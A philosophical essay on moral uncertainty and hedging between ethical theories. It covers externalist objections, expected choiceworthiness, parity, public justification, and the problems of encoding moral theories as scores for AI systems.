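Harman argues that blaming Max only for how he came to hold his beliefs understates his guilt. She adds that people can arrive at terrible moral beliefs without being negligent, because ethics is hard. MacAskill and colleagues also cite the difficulty of ethics, but use it to argue that people should be uncertain.

Harman's own view, which she calls Actualism, is that a person's moral beliefs are usually irrelevant to what she ought to do, though her other beliefs still count. One of her examples is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent confident that he should, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If breaking the promise is a wrong of size 1, then under MEC Bob should break it whenever the speaker's view makes the lessons a wrong of more than size 9. Harman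 thinks he should teach Sue anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he refused.

Bernard is an American slaveholder in the early 1800s. He is 90 per cent confident that he is required to beat slaves who disobey, though he thinks failing to do so would be only a minor wrong. He has 10 per cent credence in the abolitionist view that the beatings are deeply wrong. Hedging would rightly lead Bernard to refrain, but Harman thinks it gives him the wrong reason. In her view, he should refrain because he knows he would be beating captive people, whether or not an abolitionist has given him doubts.

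Bob and Bernard have similar credences, and each has a small chance of doing something that may be gravely wrong. A rule based only on credences and stakes must therefore give them similar advice. This counts against hedging, since few people would want Bob to take the advice.

MacAskill and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing how well a person's choices fit her moral beliefs from whether those beliefs are true. Someone deceived by an evil demon can reason well and still know almost nothing. Similarly, Max may act as a conscientious person with his beliefs would and still deserve blame. On this account, the second step of Harman's argument is false when applied to the third "ought".

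Harman anticipates a reply of this kind. She says that claims about an "ought" that depends on only part of a person's outlook may be true but are not interesting. Suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is not. We can ask what she should believe based only on what Tom says, but the answer is not interesting.

Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that the answer is interesting because it tells a person what would count as her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. This reply works well for Susan. Nora is ignoring evidence she already has, whereas it is hard to say what Susan is ignoring. The reply is less comforting for Bob, whose best try at acting rightly may be to let his daughter down.

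According to MacAskill and colleagues, Sepielli also argues that the relevant credences are those a person ought to have. Bob might then give the speaker's view a credence much lower than 10 per cent. Harman considers this revision too, and replies that if people can be justified in moral beliefs they took from others, Max may be justified in his. Her argument therefore does not refute hedging as an account of trying to do right, but a person who hedges can still be to blame for what she does.

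Harman also compares acting with reasoning. Mary trusts a bad method of reasoning, but that does not mean she should believe its conclusions. George reasons well, but someone he respects has told him that his method is bad, and he has 10 per cent credence that this person is right. George should plausibly become a little less confident in his conclusion. Harman does not deny this, which concedes more than she needs to. If doubts about reasoning can change what George should believe, we need an explanation of why doubts about morality cannot change what Bob should do. Harman says only that the two subjects may differ.

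### Caring about rightness as such

Brian Weatherson is a normative externalist, meaning he holds that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral standards and not on her beliefs about them. One of his objections to hedging is that it requires the wrong kind of motive. This draws on Michael Smith's 1994 argument that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their friends and children. Smith thought that someone who cared only about doing what she believed to be right would have a fetish about morality. Jane can seem to have this fetish if she orders the risotto only to avoid possibly doing wrong, without being moved by the suffering of geese.

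MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. If Jane cared about honesty and kindness but not about whether her acts were right, discovering that she had been wrong about animals would give her no reason to start caring about them. They also describe someone who must press one of two buttons and knows only that pressing the first is right according to both of her moral theories, while pressing the second is right according to one and wrong according to the other. Rightness is all she has to go on, so she should press the first button, and it would be odd to call her a fetishist for doing so.

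Their most effective reply builds on Weatherson's concession that someone can properly avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. It should then be equally proper to hedge about the moral value of such qualities. For example, someone unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice has good reason to prefer an act that would express only compassion. Much moral uncertainty is like this. A medical review board may care about both patients' autonomy and their well-being, and be unsure only how to weigh the two.

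The reply succeeds where a person already cares about what each theory values. Susan can care about the chimpanzee while doubting how much its life counts. The reply is less convincing in the case of Kira, who avoided lentil curry because of a theory she was 99.9 per cent sure was false. Her only concern about the curry is that eating it might be wrong. Weatherson's complaint is therefore most plausible when people hedge against strange theories with enormous stakes, which is where hedging was already least attractive.

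Weatherson must also explain why doubts about morality differ from doubts about facts. According to a review of his book *Normative Externalism*, he considers the demand to treat them alike the best argument against his view. He grants that he treats them differently but argues that this is not a problem. Harman reports that Weatherson compared moral uncertainty to uncertainty about one's own good in an earlier article, and argued that rules requiring people to avoid moral risk look implausible when applied to their own interests. The rules she lists as his targets tell people to avoid acts that may well be wrong, or to minimise the chance of acting wrongly. MEC weighs that chance against other considerations, so the comparison may be less damaging to it.

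### Whether anyone needs the third "ought"

Hedden makes a more cautious case. Suppose you give a friend with a headache pills that you reasonably believe are painkillers but are actually rat poison. Philosophers introduced the subjective "ought" for cases like this because people may be unable to learn the facts, they need advice they can use, and ignorance of the facts often excuses what they do. Hedden doubts that any of these reasons supports a similar "ought" for people who are uncertain about morality.

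He suggests that moral truths may never be out of reach. If people can know them by thought alone, as many philosophers believe, anyone could in principle work them out. This does not help someone who has to act now. Someone betting on a digit of π still needs odds if she has not calculated it yet. Susan also has to choose without knowing the moral truth, because her patients will die before she can work it out.

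Hedden argues that ordinary reasons already explain why an uncertain person should think further about morality. In his view, only hedging requires a new "ought", and he shares Weatherson's suspicion of the motives behind it. MacAskill and colleagues respond by extending Susan's case. Suppose she could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought carefully about chimpanzees and explains her conclusions. It seems that Susan should buy it. Yet on either of her moral theories, buying the letter and then acting rightly is worse than acting rightly at once and keeping the $5. They conclude that a view on which she should simply do what is right cannot explain why she should buy the letter.

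Hedden could reply that the true theory, whichever it is, will favour buying the letter if Susan would otherwise probably make the wrong choice. He says something similar about deliberation in general. The letter example is therefore not decisive, but the reply leaves Susan without guidance if no letter is available.

Hedden's argument about excuses is more successful. A brutal upbringing may partly excuse a violent man, but there is no sense of "ought" in which he ought to have been violent. Similarly, even if moral ignorance sometimes excuses people, it does not follow that there is a sense of "ought" that depends on their moral beliefs.

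He can also explain much of what seems wrong with people who act against their own moral beliefs. Suppose someone is certain that one act is better than another but does the worse one. If her belief is true, she has acted wrongly, and if it is false, she has a moral belief she ought not to have. The same explanation might cover Jane, but then if animals do not matter, her only fault is having taken seriously the idea that they do. Some externalists go further and deny that moral recklessness is wrong.

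MacAskill and colleagues allow that the third "ought" may describe what a rational person with the same credences would do if they cared about acting rightly, rather than a moral requirement. It can still apply to people who don't care, just as Kant's shopkeeper does what an honest person would do even though he gives correct change only because it is good for business. This is enough to give the theory of moral uncertainty something to study, but it does not refute Hedden, who could agree about how a conscientious person would behave and still deny that this settles what anyone morally ought to do.

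Hedden also doubts that one formal theory could include every credible moral view. Suppose you may keep $1,000 or give it to charity, but if you give it, you should give online because a posted cheque would arrive later. Keeping the money and giving it online are both permissible, so it seems that MEC must score them equally. By the same reasoning, it must score keeping the money and posting a cheque equally. Giving online and posting a cheque then have the same score, although giving online is better. This is a problem for MEC but not for the idea that credences matter. Hedden admits that he has no compelling argument against the view that there are truths about how morally uncertain people should act which no formal theory captures.

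### Desires, beliefs and moral confidence

Both sides usually assume that people can have credences in moral theories. Such credences are hard to explain if, as non-cognitivists hold, moral judgements are desires or something like them rather than beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a person's confidence in a moral claim can vary independently of the importance the claim gives to an act. Someone may have little confidence that an autonomous life has great value, and much more confidence that bodily pleasure has moderate value. A desire seems to have only its strength, which could represent confidence or importance but not both.

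They consider several ways around this difficulty. A non-cognitivist might say that a person is confident in a moral judgement if new information would be unlikely to change it. But someone who adopts the opinions of whichever newspaper she read last may be very confident each time. The non-cognitivist might instead appeal to desires about desires, so that the strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises shows how important she thinks it is to keep them, and the strength of her desire to have that desire shows how confident she is that she should. But if a demon will harm her family unless she wants to keep all her promises, she will strongly desire to want this without becoming any more confident. Complete certainty would also have no corresponding desire, because there is no strongest possible desire.

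A more recent proposal is that a moral judgement expresses both a desire and a belief, so the belief might account for a person's confidence in the judgement. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that explaining moral uncertainty is surprisingly difficult for non-cognitivists, though perhaps not impossible.

They treat this as a problem for non-cognitivism, because people are obviously unsure about morality and leading non-cognitivists accept that they must explain it. That seems fair. But the methods for hedging require credences that behave like probabilities, and a non-cognitivist could explain why people feel unsure without explaining how they could have such credences.

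### Uncertainty about the rules themselves

Suppose Kira accepts that her credences matter but is unsure how they should affect her choice. Under MEC she should order the curry, but under the favourite-theory rule she should order the pork pie. She needs another rule to choose between these two, and she may be unsure about that one too. Weatherson argues that this leads to an infinite regress.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that the argument confuses two claims. Kira may be able to doubt any given rule, but it does not follow that she can doubt all of them at once, just as any lottery ticket may win but not all of them can. Human minds are also limited, and few people could even understand a doubt four levels up. The book sketches a procedure for everyone else. If Kira has no doubts about a moral theory, she follows it. Otherwise she follows her rule for moral uncertainty. If she doubts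 that rule too, she moves up another level, and continues until she reaches a rule she does not doubt.

This answers the charge of an endless regress for most people, but it has odd results. A rule Kira has never considered counts as one she does not doubt, so reflecting on it might leave her without guidance. MacAskill and colleagues also admit that the procedure does not allow for acting on a rule while being slightly unsure of it, and they leave that problem for others to solve.

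They also concede that the procedure applies to Kira whether or not she believes in it. They argue that every theory must impose something in this way, since even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" applies to people who reject it. An externalist can then ask why the true moral theory should not apply to Kira in the same way. The best answer is that cases like Susan's show a need for advice at the next level up, but externalists dispute those cases. The regress therefore does not show that hedging is incoherent, but it weakens the complaint that externalists judge people by standards they may not accept.

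Philosophers of moral uncertainty do test their own foundations. Gustafsson gave up the favourite-theory rule he had defended, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt became less sure that MEC was better than bargaining. Researchers in the field have not agreed on a rule, nor have they settled with the externalists whether one is needed.

Gustafsson changed his mind because the rule can lead to a plan that is worse according to every theory a person takes seriously, but this does not settle that question either. An externalist can accept this criticism, because it requires the person to consider only factual uncertainty, about which theory the next paper will support. If one of those theories is true, the plan is wrong. But splitting the vial is also wrong according to all of Susan's theories, and the externalist thinks she should follow them there.

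## Whether hedging between theories misrepresents ethics

Externalists deny that moral doubt changes what a person ought to do. The charge of formalism is a different objection, because someone can agree that moral doubt matters and still think that a list of theories, each with a probability and a set of scores, represents it badly.

### Ignorance of a standard and the absence of one

Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness in debates about safe and ethical AI. They use "normative uncertainty" for unknown features of an environment that a system must learn in order to behave optimally, and "normative indeterminacy" for the lack of any prior standard or consensus for the setting in which people will use the system. More data can reduce the uncertainty, but when there is no standard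 to learn, people have to deliberate and set one.

An earlier version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) had given an example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a set of public arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a risky use. The two sides were judging safety by different standards, one suited to contracts between Amazon and its customers and the other to protecting vulnerable people from the state. Further tests of the software would not show which standard applies.

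Dobbe and colleagues then connect this to an old puzzle about vagueness. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, no single removal seems to turn it into a non-heap. Epistemicists hold that there is an exact cut-off, although nobody knows where it is. Some others hold that even someone who knew everything about the universe would find no cut-off, and still others that it lies wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it. Dobbe and colleagues place MacAskill with the epistemicists. As they read him, any available ethical action must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as any other. In 2019 they wrote that this approach "holds out for some 'Platonic value function'", a hierarchy of values that a capable machine could learn.

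This criticism is fair to maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which needs a definite difference between every pair of options. It is much less fair to MacAskill's work as a whole. His article on voting, which the 2019 paper lists in its references, is about theories that only rank options. In their book, he, Bykvist and Ord also allow for theories on which some options are incomparable, and try to keep those theories from making every choice incomparable. Someone can be unsure which theory is true without thinking that the true one answers every question.

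The 2021 article also pairs epistemicism with preference learning, and illustrates it with Stuart Russell's principle that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. That principle fits the robot in the off-switch example, which is unsure what its user wants, but Susan, the doctor with one vial, would learn little about the moral status of chimpanzees by watching how people behave. The article therefore uses "normative uncertainty" in a different sense from the work it criticises.

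Defining indeterminacy as a lack of consensus causes a further problem. A moral realist can accept that a society lacks consensus on a question without concluding that it has no right answer. Americans had no consensus about slavery in 1800, but few people now think that the question had no right answer. Dobbe and colleagues would need a separate argument to conclude from disagreement about face recognition that there is no moral fact about it.

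They make a stronger case about what happens if the standard really is absent. A designer who fills in a table of credences and scores will get a winner, or occasionally a tie, whether or not the scores describe anything. The designer can't tell from the result whether the verdict is well founded or rests on invented numbers.

### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang explains more precisely how a choice can lack a best answer. She calls two options "on a par" if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. A choice between them is what she calls a hard choice, and it may matter a great deal which one a person takes.

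Suppose a city is choosing between two systems for allocating hospital appointments. System A gets people seen sooner on average, and system B treats rich and poor districts more equally. An official who has thought about it carefully finds neither better. If the systems were equally good, any small improvement to A would make it better than B. But when the supplier makes A slightly faster, the official still finds neither better, so the systems were not equally good.

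A single score for each option cannot represent this. If A and the improved A both had the same score as B, the improvement would be worth nothing, which is false. A range of weights represents it better. Suppose A scores 10 for speed and 5 for equality, B scores 5 for speed and 10 for equality, and any weight for speed between 40 and 60 per cent is defensible.

| | Speed weighted at 40% | Speed weighted at 60% |
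|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 |
| A, slightly faster | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| B | 8 | 7 |

The faster version of A beats the original at both weights, but neither version beats B at both. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this sort of representation, which uses ranges or several values instead of one number, among the alternatives to ordinary utility functions.

The official can also hedge with such a theory. Suppose she has 70 per cent credence in it and 30 per cent in a second theory that uses the same scale. The first theory puts A somewhere between 1 point behind B and 1 point ahead. If the second puts B ahead by 4, A's weighted lead lies between −1.9 and −0.5, so B wins at every defensible weight. If the second puts B ahead by only 1, A's lead lies between −1 and 0.4, and the choice remains open. So formal methods can represent something close to parity,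 and hedging settles some hard choices but not others. (A defender of parity might object that a range of weights represents indecision between several exact rankings, whereas parity is a relation of its own.)

Chang argues that when a person's reasons are on a par and leave a choice open, the person can commit to one option and so "create new will-based reasons" for it. Someone who commits to equality in this way creates a reason to favor it rather than discovering that it matters more. A credence can't represent this commitment, because credences measure how likely it is that something is already true.

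Chang developed this account for one person or one authority, and Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge that they reinterpret it by extending it to groups with different interests and unequal power. This extension loses much of the account. They mention residents of Phoenix who complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in a test of Waymo's self-driving cars. A resident who wants the cars gone and a manager who wants them to stay each have a clear ranking. Neither finds the options on a par, and they have no common will with which to commit to one.

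The practical advice in the 2021 article doesn't depend on parity. The article recommends that developers let the people affected help define the problem, keep channels open for dissent at every later stage, and preserve the option of not building the system. Dobbe and colleagues admit it is an open question whether refusing bad systems can by itself lead to a more just society. Deliberation also has to end at some point, and a group that ends it by voting is also using a formula to decide.

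### A doubtful person and a divided public

Iason Gabriel's objection is more political than mathematical. He argued in 2020 that the central task for alignment theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true moral theory. He doubts that any current theory is the whole truth. Following John Rawls, he argues that even if one were, its discoverers could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so a powerful machine built on it would impose some people's values on the rest. Gabriel adds that the moral parliament does not solve this problem, because anyone who used it would still have to justify the result to people with different but reasonable credences.

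Moral doubt and moral disagreement are different problems. Imagine a town where half the residents are certain that utilitarianism is true and half are certain that Kant was right, and they disagree about how to run the hospital. In a second town, every resident has 50 per cent credence in each theory, so they are all uncertain but have no moral disagreement. A weighted average of the two theories gives the second town an answer that its residents have reason to accept. An official in the first town could do the same calculation with the same figures, but the result would not follow from any resident's beliefs.

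The two problems also differ in that a citizen overruled by an official may have a grievance even if the decision was correct, whereas Susan does not wrong a theory by setting it aside when she has little credence in it.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024) give the best reply to Gabriel's objection in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*. They start from public reason liberalism, the view that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to every reasonable person, and ask whether someone who is uncertain about morality should want governments to follow this rule.

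The argument compares two kinds of mistake, enforcing a law that is really unjustified and failing to enforce one that is justified. Let q be the probability that a disputed law is justified, F the cost of enforcing it wrongly, and N the cost of wrongly doing without it. Under MEC, the government should hold back when

(1 − q) × F > q × N

Barrett and Schmidt give several reasons to expect this to be true of laws that some reasonable people reject. Their objections are evidence that the law is wrong, which lowers q. Public reason liberals may also be right that coercing people who reasonably object is disrespectful or damages trust. Many moral theories also hold that coercion needs special justification, while no plausible theory holds that failing to coerce is wrong in itself.

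They also set a low bar for justification, so that a law passes if each reasonable person finds it tolerable or better than nothing. They illustrate this with two reasonable people and three possible laws:

| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person's view | Disastrous | OK | Great | Disastrous |
| Second person's view | Disastrous | OK | Disastrous | Great |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, none would pass, and both people would be left with no law, which is disastrous for both. With the low bar, Law 1 passes. Someone with equal credence in the two people's moral views would probably choose Law 1 too, so hedging and public justification would lead to the same compromise. The choice depends on how much each outcome is worth. If "disastrous" is −10 and "OK" is 2, MEC selects Law 1 as long as "great" is worth less than 14. Above 14, it selects a law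 that a reasonable person considers disastrous.

The first formula has the same feature. With q at 0.7, F at 5 and N at 1, the government should not enforce the law, because 1.5 is greater than 0.7. If N rises to 10, it should enforce the law despite the objections, because 1.5 is less than 7. Barrett and Schmidt accept this and conclude that public justification is a weighty principle that high enough moral stakes can override. They assume MEC throughout, including its comparisons between theories, but suggest that voting or bargaining methods, which need no such comparisons, might also support public justification.

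This answers the objection that hedging leaves no room for other people's views. It also helps public reason liberals, whose critics say that ideals such as respect and political community are as controversial as any other moral claim. A person who is unsure whether those ideals are correct still has some reason to act on them. But this would not satisfy a citizen in the first town. She can learn that the official counted her objection as evidence and gave some weight to the possibility that overruling her is disrespectful, but still overruled her based on credences she does not share.

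Gabriel recognises a different weakness in his own approach. People in many periods have accepted serious injustices, and he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. If all the citizens of a country agreed, by a perfectly fair procedure, on principles that ignore the suffering of animals, a designer with 10 per cent credence that this suffering matters greatly would still have a reason to object. Fairness between citizens and doubt about morality are therefore separate considerations, and a designer needs to take account of both.

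### MacAskill's warning against quick conclusions

Several arguments for hedging share a simple form. Some moral theories condemn an act and no theory condemns avoiding it, so a person unsure which theory is right should avoid it. Jane's reason for preferring risotto to foie gras has this form, as does part of Barrett and Schmidt's case against coercion. In 2019 MacAskill himself warned against drawing practical conclusions from simple hedging arguments.

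An option that looks safe may become risky once a person considers one more theory. Suppose Jane is choosing between risotto and beef from cattle that lived well. If she is unsure only about whether eating meat is wrong, the risotto is the safe choice. But she may also have some credence in total utilitarianism, on which it can be good to bring animals with pleasant lives into existence, as people do by buying beef. The risotto is then no longer at least as good on every view, so Jane has to compare how much is at stake on each, and reasonable people make that comparison differently.

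MacAskill's warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that he treated ethics as arithmetic. He and his co-authors also ask for numbers only where a theory supplies them. The warning is less reassuring for engineers. A philosopher who finds the calculations too uncertain can decline to draw a conclusion, but a machine that relies on them will act on whatever figures it has unless its designer has also specified when it should stop and ask.

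### Theories rewritten as scores

Tan Zhi-Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in 2020 that alignment researchers drew on a narrow range of philosophy. They tended to assume that knowledge is best stored in neural networks, that machines should learn values from behaviour, that people are driven by something like reward, that rationality means maximising expected value, and that ethics is about outcomes. Tan worried more that their formal ideas of "value" and "rationality" were mistaken than that they would pick the wrong values. Tan's remedy was to take more philosophical traditions seriously. On some readings of Confucian philosophy, for example, social norms matter in themselves and not only because they help individuals get what they prefer.

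Tan called the list a subjective impression, based mainly on what was discussed on an online forum and in a newsletter. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, replied that its selections reflected his own interests and made the field look narrower than it was. He also thought that researchers could avoid many of these questions by building systems that carry out particular tasks as people intend, without any definition of the good. He added that a reward function that scores whole sequences of events can express any moral view. Tan agreed that such a function can express almost anything, but doubted that a machine trained on rewards would learn a concept like promising well enough to apply it in unfamiliar situations.

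In this exchange, Tan cites moral uncertainty as one reason for consulting more traditions. Someone who hedges between moral theories could easily add Confucian ethics to her list, but she would find it harder to hedge over the method itself. If she gives some credence to the view that rational choice does not mean maximising expected value, and then averages over that view along with the others, she has already assumed that it is false.

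The 2024 paper makes a similar point about the standard theory of rational choice. Tan and colleagues criticise alignment researchers for treating preferences as the basis of human values, a criticism that does not apply to philosophers who start from moral theories. But they also argue that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, and MacAskill and Ord's main argument for MEC is an analogy with expected utility theory. If Tan and colleagues are right, MEC loses much of its support. The case for hedging is weakened less, because the book allows that whatever rule is correct for uncertainty about facts should replace the simple average. Tan and colleagues also say that they kept their arguments brief on purpose and do not aim to settle any one thesis.

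Shah's point about expressive power suggests a test. We can take a theory that its defenders do not state in numbers, write it as a scoring function, and see what the function leaves out.

Virtue ethics is the simplest case. Two neighbours bring soup to a sick man, one out of kindness and the other to be named in his will. A function that scores acts by their effects gives both acts the same score. A programmer could add a term for motive, but a machine that brings soup to collect the points for kindness is closer to the second neighbour. On this theory, it also takes a person of good character to see how much honesty or courage a situation calls for. The scores can record such a person's judgements about past cases, but someone with good character has to make those judgements first.

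Particularists hold that moral judgement does not rest on general principles, because a feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, for example, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the act worse. A programmer therefore can't capture particularism by giving each feature a fixed weight, but could match a particularist's verdicts by scoring every combination of features separately. However, just 20 features, each either present or absent, produce 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody could score them all, and a particularist would add that another feature might change any of the scores.

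Contractualism, in the version associated with T. M. Scanlon, judges an act by whether one could justify it to each person affected, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Many contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and refuse to add up small complaints from a crowd. Suppose we can save one person from a loss of 100 or a thousand people from a loss of 1 each. We can score the contractualist view by the largest complaint left standing, and the utilitarian view by total loss:

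| | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|
| Help the one | −1,000 | −1 |
| Help the thousand | −100 | −100 |

Each column gives the right verdict for its theory. But MEC favours helping the one person only if our credence in contractualism is above about 90 per cent, or above 99.99 per cent if a million people face small losses. Contractualism's distinctive claim is that no number of small complaints can outweigh a grave one, yet under MEC they can outweigh it through the utilitarian column. Variance normalisation avoids this result, but in a choice between two options it follows whichever theory has more credence, so slightly more credence in utilitarianism would decide the case against the one person.

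In all three cases the scores can reproduce a theory's verdicts while leaving out the reasons for them. How much this matters depends on who uses the scores. A person who hedges between Scanlon and Mill understands both, and writes down numbers only when she has to choose. If someone proposes a new option, she can use the reasons to work out a new score. A machine that received only the numbers cannot do that, and must extrapolate from them or wait for new ones. Relatedly, Gabriel notes that an agent following a Kantian or contractualist theory would have to grasp what a reason is. The charge of formalism is therefore much stronger against the gridworld agents, with their hand-set numbers, than against the philosophers whose methods those agents use.

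### Who chooses the credences

Susan hedges using her own credences and is responsible for the result, whereas someone who designs a hedging machine chooses credences that will govern other people. Small differences in those credences can have large effects.

Suppose a school canteen buys a system to plan its meals, and the designer uses Kira's table. Lentil curry beat clam linguine in that table because Kira had 10 per cent credence in a theory on which clams matter. If we lower that figure and keep her other credences in proportion, the dishes tie at about 3.6 per cent. A designer with 3 per cent credence in the theory would therefore serve the children linguine, and one with 4 per cent would serve them curry. It is hard to see how either designer could defend her figure against the other's.

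Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways to choose credences for a government, and they apply to the canteen as well:

- **One person's actual credences.** The argument then has force only for that person, or for others whose credences are similar.
- **A range of rational credences.** Nobody has to pick an exact figure, but someone must say where the range ends.
- **The beliefs of a whole population, treated as if they were one person's credences.** Someone has to decide whose beliefs count and how to combine them.

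Barrett and Schmidt do not choose between them. The range seems the most promising for a machine, because it shows which decisions depend on disputed figures. If any credence from 1 to 20 per cent in the theory about clams is rational, the pork pie is never the best option, so the system can rule it out. Clams and curry are each best in part of the range, so the system could leave the choice between them to the school.

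The range does not limit the designer's choice of theories. Leaving a theory out has the same effect as giving it a credence of zero, and the children's parents may never notice the omission. Including more traditions, as Tan calls for, would help, but a designer who adds Confucian ethics while knowing little about it still has to decide how likely it is to be true.

Refusing to hedge does not avoid the problem. A machine that follows a single theory gives that theory a credence of 1, and a machine that follows its owner's preferences also has a built-in moral assumption. Hedging at least requires the designer to write her assumptions down. If she publishes them, parents can point out that 4 per cent is too low or that a theory is missing, which is close to the kind of dissent that Dobbe and colleagues want developers to invite. But publishing the figures does not give parents any right to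 change them, which depends on the school's contract with the supplier and on who has the authority to decide what the children eat.
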